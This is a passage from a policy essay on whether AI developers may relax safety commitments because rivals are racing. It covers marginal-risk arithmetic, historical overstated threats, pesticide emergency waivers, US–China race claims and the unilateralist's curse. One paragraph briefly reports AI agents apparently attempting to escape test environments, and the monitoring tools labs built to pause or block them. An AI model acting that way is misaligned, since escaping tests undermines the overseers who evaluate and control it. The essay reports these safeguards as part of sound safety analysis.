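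Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 has a looser condition. The company said that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry uses them, and that whether it adopts the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It didn't say how many others would have to do so, or what evidence it would need.

OpenAI's clause is the strictest of these because it requires proof that the rival has acted and limits how far OpenAI can follow. That limit could still be very low, because if the worst developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and remain more protective. Anthropic has stronger rules on approval. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.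 However, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Marginal risk

The reasoning behind these clauses is that a developer should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what would exist anyway because of others. Suppose six developers each plan to deploy a system with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and suppose those chances are independent. The chance that at least one of the six causes a catastrophe is

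1 − 0.98^6 ≈ 11.4%

If one developer holds back and the other five go ahead, the chance falls from 11.4% to 9.6%. Each of the six can therefore truthfully say that it adds only 1.8 percentage points and that most of the danger comes from the others. On this way of counting, none of them is responsible for the 11.4%.

If people would accept a total 5% chance of catastrophe for the benefits of AI, two such systems would stay within that limit, at just under 4%, but a third would raise the total to 5.9%. Yet each of the six developers, checking only its own 1.8 points, would find itself well within the limit.

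Marginal risk also falls as the world gets more dangerous. If the other developers together created a 50% chance of catastrophe, the same system, with its 2% chance of causing one, would add only one percentage point, because half the time the catastrophe would happen anyway. A dire status quo can therefore make almost any deployment look acceptable, even though the system itself is no safer.

The benefits should also be measured by what the new system adds. If five systems can already help design new drugs, a sixth may add very little, even though it adds nearly as much risk as the first. A developer that counts only the risk its system adds but counts all of its system's benefits will nearly always decide to deploy.

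The 11.4% figure depends on the six risks being independent. If all the developers train their systems in the same way, one hidden flaw might affect them all, so either every system would be safe or none would. The total risk would then be only 2%, and the sixth deployment would add no risk. The total could also be higher than 11.4% if competition leads each developer to test less.

If Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by its own marginal risk, its rules require it to report how its competitors' safeguards compare, what good continuing would do, and what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation. It has also promised to acknowledge when the absolute risk from its models is significant. These are good rules, because they make it harder to present an 11% absolute risk as only a 2% marginal one. But Anthropic defines marginal risk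 analysis in terms of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and those risks may be avoidable.

### How each deployment changes the next decision

Suppose the same six developers have different attitudes. A will deploy whatever happens. Each of the others would rather wait, and will deploy only if the risk from everybody else becomes high enough to make waiting seem pointless.

| Developer | Deploys once the risk from others reaches | Total risk after it deploys |
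|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 2.0% |
| B | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| C | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| D | 5% | 7.8% |
| E | 7% | 9.6% |
| F | 9% | 11.4% |

Only A wanted to go first, but all six developers end up deploying. A's deployment makes the status quo bad enough for B to deploy, B's makes it bad enough for C, and so on. Each of the last five can honestly point to a danger that already existed, but four of them also helped create the danger the next developer used as its excuse.

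Marginal risk gives the wrong answer for most of these developers because it assumes that the others won't react. C would calculate that holding back lowers the total by 1.8 points. But if C holds back, the risk stays at 4.0%, which is too low for D to deploy, so E and F don't deploy either, and the total falls by more than seven points. The calculation is right only for F, because no other developer's decision depends on F's.

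If the others would all deploy anyway, C would prevent only its own share by holding back. So the dispute over this argument is mostly about how much competitors react to each other.

There is decent evidence that rivals do react. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The company also behaves as if its progress could speed up others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

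A developer can also worsen the status quo while warning about it. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 each company published a paper calling for a global slowdown, and within the same fortnight each released a new flagship model and filed to sell shares to the public. Both companies may sincerely prefer a slower race, as Developers B to F all would.

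### The case for staying in the race

Anthropic's main defence is that a careful developer can do more good inside the race than outside it. A company that dropped out would lose access to the most capable models, which it needs for safety research, and governments and competitors would have less reason to listen to it.

Amodei adds that other companies copy good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says the companies then nearly always become more interested in those practices. He concludes that a company working this way could make the total risk lower than if it didn't exist. This is a stronger claim than saying the company's marginal risk is small, because it implies that the marginal risk is negative.

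In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that not building AI could simply leave it to authoritarian powers. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports Anthropic's view that if one developer paused, the lead would mostly pass to whoever continued. An agreement to pause would be better but hard to enforce. Training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", the company said in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), and anyone who secretly continued might take the lead.

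The other defence concerns honesty. Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options: keep the commitment and pause, keep it but use the emergency clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. The first would mean falling behind. The second would tempt the company to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer the third, since a promise that a company won't keep misleads the people who rely on it. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that its models had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could trigger a very expensive pause.

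With a pause at stake, a company would be very tempted to conclude that it hadn't crossed the research threshold, and the judgement can be very close. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in Anthropic's private August risk report implied that AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling that defines the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

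Anthropic has also slowed its own AI development. Lotz reports that it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, although no security incident forced the delay. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

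### The case against

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that by racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, Anthropic encourages others to race as well. This might be a fair exchange if its safety practices were good enough, but he considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company doesn't have to be first to set an example. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, agrees that the Race to the Top, the company's effort to raise safety standards by example, still works to some extent when the company isn't in the lead.

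GovAI's researchers are more sympathetic, but they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown that the company thought the danger was serious, and might have pushed governments to act. Publishing a report that justifies deployment despite an unacceptable risk wouldn't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own, which would add to the careless competition Anthropic feared.

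Some critics think safety researchers shouldn't support Anthropic at all. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged employees who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. In November, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company losing the allies who helped to make it.

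Bengio's advice raises the same problem for an individual engineer, who may stay at a company because somebody less careful would take the job, just as the company stays in the race because somebody less careful would take the lead. If safety staff leave and the company continues without them, its models could become more dangerous. But leaving could slow the race if the company can't easily replace them or if their departure draws public attention. A single resignation probably does little either way, so calling for many people to leave together makes more sense than leaving alone.

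The critics are right that the difficulty of acting alone is a much better argument for a joint pause than for going ahead. Anthropic accepts part of this and has called for an agreement between several well-funded developers, with rules on what would start and end a pause. But it could go further by naming the competitors whose verified pause would be enough for it to pause too. In Appendix A, Anthropic promises only to match competitors' safety, and only if all the relevant ones are careful.

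OpenAI, by contrast, says the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That fits premise 5, since a company has no obvious right to choose for everybody. But competition between the companies determines the pace until governments do.

The dispute also depends on how much a company can slow down by itself. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but the six-week delay at his company, Anthropic, shows that a short delay is feasible. He describes six weeks as "very substantial" in such a close race. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. A company working at double its earlier speed makes up a six-week delay in the next six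 weeks.

The company may also confuse its own survival with the world's. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it built AI that improves itself. That could tempt the company to take large risks to save itself.

### Showing that a rival is worse and that deploying would help

Having a safer AI system than a rival's isn't enough to justify deploying it. Suppose a careless rival will deploy a system with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a careful developer has one with a 2% chance. If both deploy and the risks are independent, the total risk rises to 11.8%. The careful developer's deployment makes the world safer only if it also cuts the rival's risk by almost a fifth, to about 8.2% or less. The developer could do this, for example, by publishing safety methods that the rival adopts.

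The argument is much stronger if only one developer can win. Suppose the first superintelligence prevents any others, and the careful developer has an even chance of getting there first. By competing, it lowers the risk from 10% to 6%, the average of its own 2% and the rival's 10%. But if the competition makes both sides rush, so that the careful system's risk rises to 6% and the rival's to 15%, the average is 10.5%, slightly worse than letting the rival win unopposed. Today's AI companies sell their models alongside each other, so the earlier calculation fits them better, though this one may fit a race to superintelligence.

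A third party should compare a developer with its rival to determine whether the rival really is worse. Every developer except the most careless can point to one that is worse, so five of the six in the example could make the argument truthfully. Developers may also overrate the danger from a competitor whose work they can't see, and competitors have commercial reasons to keep that work secret. METR's study of Anthropic suggests a solution. Although Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. An evaluator with similar access to several companies could announce which had the weakest safeguards without revealing how any of them trains its models.

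The limited public evidence doesn't suggest that one leading company is careful and the other reckless. After a series of incidents with AI agents, OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its staff to worrying behaviour and automatically pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert within 30 minutes. Anthropic built a similar tool, which blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, according to Fortune (2026). *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that leaders of several of the largest AI companies also backed the call for a slowdown in September. Such public support is weak evidence of caution, however. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's earlier call to slow down was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

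Anthropic's delay is a small test of how rivals react. Its fear will look more justified if they use the six weeks to get ahead and weaken their safeguards. If they delay their own training for similar reasons, the fear will look exaggerated, and a longer delay will be worth trying. One delay won't settle this, since companies change their schedules for many reasons, but several announced delays would be much more informative than more argument about what rivals might do.

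A developer should also have to show that it needs to deploy the system, rather than just build and study it. Safety researchers need access to a capable model, but they don't need the public to have it. Anthropic can continue its research for a while without releasing new models. In the longer run, the research depends on revenue from customers, and a company with nothing new to sell will probably lose influence. That justifies releasing something, though it could be a weaker model or one restricted to selected users.

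Influence on competitors is the part of the defence with the clearest record. The 11 safety frameworks that followed Anthropic's are good evidence that companies copy each other, and Anthropic could strengthen its case by listing specific safeguards that competitors adopted because of Anthropic. It would also have to list any safeguards that competitors dropped after February 2026 and any release dates they brought forward to keep up with Claude.

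## Evidence that actors overstate their desperation

A company that fears a careless rival may be right, may have misread the rival, or may be exaggerating because the threat helps it raise money or avoid regulation. Premise 6 requires reliable judgement, so it fails if the company is either mistaken or dishonest. Better information can correct an honest mistake, but if the company is exaggerating, the threat should be assessed by someone who doesn't benefit from the conclusion.

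### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had fled Berlin, wrote most of it. Their fear was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. A Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been an extremely dire status quo. The United States later built the bomb through the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4% of GDP in its peak year.

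Germany was not racing to build an atomic bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* explains that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. His armaments minister and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and Germany needed the raw materials and workers for other weapons.

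The Allies took years to learn that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. British intelligence concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large programme, but the Manhattan Project's director, General Leslie Groves, wasn't convinced. In November 1944, an American team searching a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg found that the German project had barely got beyond early research. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project the next month, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no serious bomb programme either.

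According to the Bulletin, Einstein and Szilard later called their involvement the greatest mistake of their lives. The Bulletin also argues that the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany. Their fear was mistaken, but starting was a good decision on the evidence they had. It is much harder to defend carrying on for the original reasons, which had disappeared by the end of 1944. Anyone who deploys an unverified AI system because of a rival should therefore say in advance what news about the rival would make them stop, and keep looking for it.

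### The missile gap

In 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence soon predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred ICBMs by about 1960, enough to destroy most of America's bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, believed this and didn't join the company's generous pension plan because he didn't expect to live to collect it.

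The estimates of how many ICBMs the Soviets had in 1961 fell as the evidence improved:

| Source of the estimate | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| National estimate made in 1959 | 140–200 |
| US Air Force | 200 |
| US Army and Navy | 50 |
| CIA, earlier in 1961 | 50–100 |
| National estimate of September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Ellsberg's later account | 4 |

The middle rows come from a 1961 CIA briefing. By early September, officials were writing that the estimate of 50 to 100 was "probably too high", according to a memo in US State Department records. The new figure of 10 to 25 appears in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, which attributes it to "new information", much of it from the first spy satellites. Ellsberg wrote that the Soviets had exactly four ICBMs, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The United States was ahead whether the Soviets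 had four or 25, so the difference matters little here.

The forecasts for later years were wrong too. For mid-1963, the Army and Navy had expected 200 Soviet ICBMs, the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700. In October 1963, American intelligence put the number of working launchers at 105 to 120, according to the US State Department.

Much of this was honest error, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged it by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. But the highest estimates came from the Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles. Its analysts may have sincerely believed their figures, but an organisation's interests can still influence its estimates if it checks welcome evidence less carefully.

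Learning that there was no missile gap did little to slow the American build-up. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that the gap did not exist, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official said publicly that the Soviet Union was the one behind. A year later, Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for that weakness, and the gamble brought the world close to nuclear war.

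AI may be even easier to misjudge than missiles, because analysts can count missile silos in satellite images but can't use those images to judge how capable a model is. The AI expert Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin, warns that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and that others may then spend heavily trying to match it.

### "Now or never" in 1914

A power can also overstate its desperation by being too pessimistic about the future. In *Better Now Than Later*, the political scientist Jack Snyder (2014) describes the paradox that every great power on the European continent thought 1914 was a good time to fight and feared that its prospects would be worse later.

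Germany had the best-known argument for fighting in 1914 rather than later. That spring, the chief of its general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the foreign minister that Russia would finish rearming within two or three years and would then be too strong to defeat, so Germany should fight before then. Russia really was growing stronger, which should have given Russia and its ally France a reason to wait. But their leaders didn't want to wait either. They had their own worries about delay, including whether the alliance would hold together in a later crisis.

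The rival governments of 1914 couldn't all have been right that waiting would reduce their chances of winning a war, because if one side's chance falls over time, its enemy's rises. Snyder suggests that power has so many dimensions that each government could concentrate on the trends that threatened it. Militarism and nationalism also led them to see a choice between war now and war later, when there might have been no war at all. About nine million soldiers died in the war, and the German, Austro-Hungarian and Russian monarchies all fell.

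The same check works for AI. If American and Chinese officials each say they must deploy now because the other side is about to pull ahead, at least one is wrong. Anyone who claims it's now or never also needs evidence that the disaster they predict will happen. Moltke's argument depended on a future war with Russia that might never have come.

### Dangers that arrived early

Assuming that such fears are always exaggerated would also have been a serious mistake. On September 20, 1949, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would get its first atomic bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest, and probably in mid-1953. The Soviets had already tested one three weeks earlier, which they built with much help from spies inside the Manhattan Project.

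Intelligence agencies first underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes and later overestimated them. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was far larger than Western governments had believed. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, largely because they believed it still had weapons that it no longer had. The first mistake contributed to the second, because analysts who had missed one secret programme were more likely to assume that Iraq was hiding another.

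Leaders sometimes ignore real emergencies. Stalin dismissed repeated warnings of a German invasion in 1941, and Israeli intelligence thought an Egyptian and Syrian attack unlikely until the morning it happened in October 1973. A decision-maker who had read only about false alarms such as the missile gap might have made the same mistake.

### Emergencies that return every year

Pesticide regulation offers a longer record of emergency claims by people who clearly benefit if the claims are accepted. American law lets a state ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for an emergency exemption to use a pesticide on a crop for which it isn't approved, but the emergency must be "urgent" and "non-routine".

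Some of these emergencies have become routine. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, counted 11 states with emergency exemptions in 2019 for sulfoxaflor, an insecticide that is highly toxic to bees. Ten of those states had received one for at least four years in a row. That summer, the EPA gave sulfoxaflor ordinary approval for the crops the exemptions covered.

Congress's auditors warned in 1991 that repeated exemptions could invite abuse. In 2018, the EPA's inspector general found that the agency had no measure of how well the exemption process protected people and the environment. So there is no official figure for how many of the American exemptions were justified.

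Better evidence comes from the EU, where member states can authorise a pesticide for up to 120 days against a danger that they can't contain by any other reasonable means. In 2018, the EU banned outdoor use of three neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, but governments continued to permit them in emergencies. The campaign group PAN Europe counted 236 emergency authorisations of banned pesticides between 2019 and 2022, nearly half of them for neonicotinoids.

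The European Food Safety Authority's findings mostly count against systematic exaggeration. It examined 17 emergency authorisations of neonicotinoids for sugar beet in 2020 and 2021 and found all 17 justified, because farmers either had no alternative or risked breeding insects that resisted the alternatives. In 2020, however, the European Commission barred Lithuania and Romania from repeating some of their exemptions. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that governments couldn't use the emergency rule to permit seeds treated with a neonicotinoid that the EU had expressly banned for that purpose. The ruling didn't assess whether farmers needed the seeds.

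A claim can therefore be true every year and still be misleading. Aphids do threaten sugar beet each spring, but a danger that returns every year is a lasting condition, which calls for an ordinary decision about whether the crop is worth the harm to bees. The food safety review didn't try to settle that question. Repeated exemptions also reduce the pressure to find an alternative. An agency that renewed the waiver for an untested AI system four years in a row would have had that time to test it.

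Britain tried a better design. From 2021 to 2024, the government approved a neonicotinoid for sugar beet each year, but farmers could use it only if scientists forecast that virus infection in the crop would exceed a threshold. In 2021 the forecast was below the threshold, so nobody used it. Officials could write a similar emergency rule for AI by setting a threshold in advance, such as a number of patients per doctor, and allowing a hospital to use an unverified tool only while the hospital exceeded it.

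### How companies used the race with China

American officials and executives often say that the United States is in a race with China to build AGI, and that losing would be a catastrophe. This argument supports some AI companies' safety exceptions and Hegseth's order to weigh risks as if at war. It combines several claims, some of which could be true without the others. China may be competing hard in AI without trying to reach AGI first, or it may be trying to without being close.

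Companies have invoked an AI race with China to seek government funding and oppose regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues that traces the race narrative back to 2017. That year, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

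In its 2025 advice to the Trump administration, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) observes that fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against regulation in both parties.

Companies also cite the AI race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China can't catch up, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Either company could be right, but each favors the policy that suits its business.

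None of this proves that the companies are lying. Transformer accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in the race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also think that some believe their own story, while others may be deliberately exaggerating it. Altman's 2017 claim looks most like an exaggeration. The later claims are harder to judge because China had a serious AI industry by then.

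### Whether China is racing

The evidence that China is trying to reach AGI first is weak. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that there were no signs that China was investing heavily in a Manhattan-style project, and that most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 only briefly mentions exploring paths to general AI. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that AGI wasn't Chinese policymakers' goal.

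Public plans are imperfect evidence, since an AGI project could be kept secret, as the Manhattan Project was. But such a project would probably need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide from satellites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI sites for the research group Epoch AI. They estimated the site's power use from its cooling equipment, then worked out how many Huawei chips it could hold. Those chips would match the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, roughly 7% of the total at the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range is only about 12% of Colossus 2.

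Other measures make China look much closer:

| Measure | China compared with the United States |
|---|---|
| A leading AI data centre, against the largest | About 7% |
| Total computing power produced, Huawei against Nvidia | About 4% |
| Data-centre capacity of all kinds | Over 24 gigawatts against 56, or about 43% |
| Best AI models | Two to three months behind in spring 2026 |

The chip figure comes from *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) give the total capacity in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* and place China at the frontier of the race to build better models. The estimate for models comes from Graylin, who says in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the gap used to be 12 to 14 months.

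Chinese companies also rent foreign chips through the cloud, which a count of China's own data centres leaves out. This year the rented chips give them the equivalent of about a million H100s, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a report in the South China Morning Post. That is nearly as much computing power as Colossus 2 has, although it is spread among many users. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* that China's rapid construction of power stations could also narrow the gap.

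The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The critics don't deny that there is competition. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke expect rivalry to continue, and Graylin calls the risks genuine. The critics are also less independent of one another than they appear. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the Wire China article and the paper behind Transformer's account, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on his work. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported think tanks that shaped American policy on China.

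On this evidence, China is a strong competitor whose best models are a few months behind America's, but it probably isn't rushing to build AGI. That doesn't put the United States in a desperate position. American officials have reason to protect their lead and watch Chinese data centres closely, but much less reason to skip safety tests. Graylin notes that China reviews its own models before public release, so a requirement to test American ones wouldn't obviously put the United States at a disadvantage.

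The United States doesn't always act as if it believed that second place meant permanent defeat. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. A government that held this belief would be unlikely to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to the country in second place. A useful test of any claim of desperation is what the claimant does when acting on the claim would require a sacrifice.

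Going faster may also fail to increase the lead. An article in Lawfare argues that others quickly copy and reverse-engineer advances in AI, so racing ahead often speeds up competitors. If Chinese developers stay a few months behind largely by learning from American models, slower American progress would slow them too. Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's progress and points out that about half of the world's AI researchers come from China. If he is right, the United States has less control over China's pace.

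Americans who wrongly insist that China is racing could also cause it to start. Transformer reports that at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said America's declared race for dominance made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

### No reliable base rate

Well-known false alarms are a biased sample of warnings. The missile gap is famous because it was a mistake, and fewer books are written about correct warnings. Some successful warnings also look false afterwards because the government prevented the disaster.

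Part of this objection doesn't apply to the two main cases, because the American response didn't prevent either danger. Hitler turned down a crash programme before Allied commandos sabotaged Germany's supply of heavy water in Norway, and the Soviet Union decided against a large early missile force in 1958, before most of the American build-up. But we still can't infer from these cases how often such fears are wrong.

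Nobody seems to have collected a fair sample of claims of desperation and checked how many were true. The closest thing is the European review of sugar beet, in which all 17 claims passed, but it would be absurd to apply that rate to nuclear weapons or superintelligence. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general base rate, only the weaker conclusions that well-informed people can badly overestimate or underestimate a rival, and that a claimant's interests are worth knowing before accepting the claim.

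Governments could collect better evidence. American agencies already have to publish a summary when they waive the safety practices for high-impact AI. If each summary also predicted the harm a delay would cause, an auditor could check the predictions a year later. After a few hundred waivers, auditors could estimate how often such predictions are accurate.

Even a high rate of false alarms wouldn't show that the people raising them were foolish. Suppose that ignoring a real threat would do ten times as much harm as responding to a false one. Responding is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the threat is real exceeds 1 in 11, so it could be reasonable to respond to every alarm even if 90% of them were false. This is the best defence of the scientists who urged Roosevelt to act.

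The defence is weaker when the response is dangerous. If deploying an untested AI system against an imaginary threat would do as much harm as ignoring a real one, deployment is justified only when the threat is more likely than not to be real. A small suspicion can justify low-risk responses such as gathering intelligence or preparing a trial, but deployment needs much better evidence.

### How far to discount a claim

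Suppose 20% of the situations in which someone might want to deploy an unverified system are really dire. People claim to be desperate in 95% of the dire situations and in 50% of the others, because the claim is useful to them. Out of 100 situations:

- 20 are dire, and people claim desperation in 19 of them.
- 80 are not dire, and people claim desperation in 40 of them.

Of the 59 claims that a situation is dire, 19 are true, so a claim has about a 32% chance of being true. That is only somewhat higher than the 20% chance we should have assigned before hearing it. The absence of a claim is stronger evidence, because only one of the 41 situations without a claim is dire, or about 2%.

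These percentages are only illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Share of situations that are dire | If 10% of the others bring a claim | If 50% do | If 95% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 9% | 5% |
| 20% | 70% | 32% | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 66% | 50% |

In the last column, people claim to be desperate as often when they aren't as when they are, so the claim is no evidence of desperation. In the first column, false claims are rare, perhaps because someone checks claims and punishes false ones, so most claims deserve belief unless real emergencies are also rare. An honest actor in a real emergency therefore has good reason to want strict checks on everyone.

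Discounting the claim raises the chance of success a gamble needs. In the earlier example, where the system was worth either 100 or −100, deploying it required a 40% chance of success in the dire status quo and 55% in the better one. With a 20% chance that things are dire, the threshold is 52%, and it falls only to about 50% after the claim. Someone who simply believed the claim would use 40% and accept gambles that are bad on average.

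Outside evidence moves the estimate much further. Suppose an independent reviewer calls a situation dire in 80% of the cases where it is and 20% of those where it isn't. If the reviewer confirms the claim, the chance that it is true rises from 32% to about 66%. If another company with an interest in the outcome independently makes the same claim, and is as reliable as the first, the chance rises to only 47%. If it is just repeating the first company's claim, the chance doesn't rise at all. The number of executives who say that America is racing China is therefore less informative than one good set of satellite images.

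Claims of desperation deserve more belief when the claimant gives something up. A hospital that asks to use an unverified tool, offers to pay for a trial and accepts an end date is behaving as it would in a real emergency. A company that asks only for the deregulation it wanted before the claimed emergency would make the same request whether or not the emergency was real.

People who want to wait can exaggerate too. Claiming that a new system would be catastrophic may help a campaign group raise money or help an established company keep out a competitor, so these claims should be discounted as well. But discounting both sides' claims doesn't make the two risks equal, because one mistake, deploying wrongly or waiting wrongly, may do much more harm than the other.

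### The unilateralist's curse

A group of actors can make a bad deployment likely even if each of them is honest and usually right. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). It arises when several actors share a goal and any one of them can take a step that affects everybody. If each relies on its own judgement, the step happens as soon as the most optimistic of them favours it.

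Suppose five developers could each deploy a system that would in fact do more harm than good. Each studies the question separately and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to deploy. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 65% with ten developers and 88% with twenty. Rendall and colleagues apply this idea to superintelligence, where the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone. If all the developers rely on the same report, though, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance stays at 10%.

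In an early case from nuclear physics, Szilard asked other physicists in 1939 not to publish evidence that a chain reaction might be possible, for fear that Germany would use it. Several agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results that spring. Within days, two German scientists had written to their country's war office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. Joliot-Curie did not want to help Hitler, but he judged the risk differently from Szilard, and once his group published, the others could no longer keep the evidence secret.

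A majority vote would largely solve the problem. If deployment required three of the five developers to agree, the chance of a wrong deployment would fall from 41% to under 1%. Requiring unanimity would block too many good systems, because a single mistaken developer could stop deployment. If each developer had a 90% chance of recognizing a good system, all five would agree only 59% of the time, while at least three would agree more than 99% of the time.

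Developers that have no way to vote can still correct for the curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that actors discuss their reasons with each other, treat others' restraint as evidence, or defer to what the group would decide. Treating restraint as evidence can greatly change a developer's estimate. Suppose one of five developers starts out thinking the system is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of the five has an independent 90% chance of judging it correctly. If this developer favours deploying and the other four have considered the same question and decided against it, the chance that the system is good is only about 1 in 730.

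Real developers read the same research and share many assumptions, so four refusals are weaker evidence than four independent opinions. They may also have held back for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a shortage of chips. A desperate developer could easily tell itself that the others are timid or don't understand the emergency, but it can check by asking them. If it knows something about the danger that they don't, it can tell them and see whether they change their minds.
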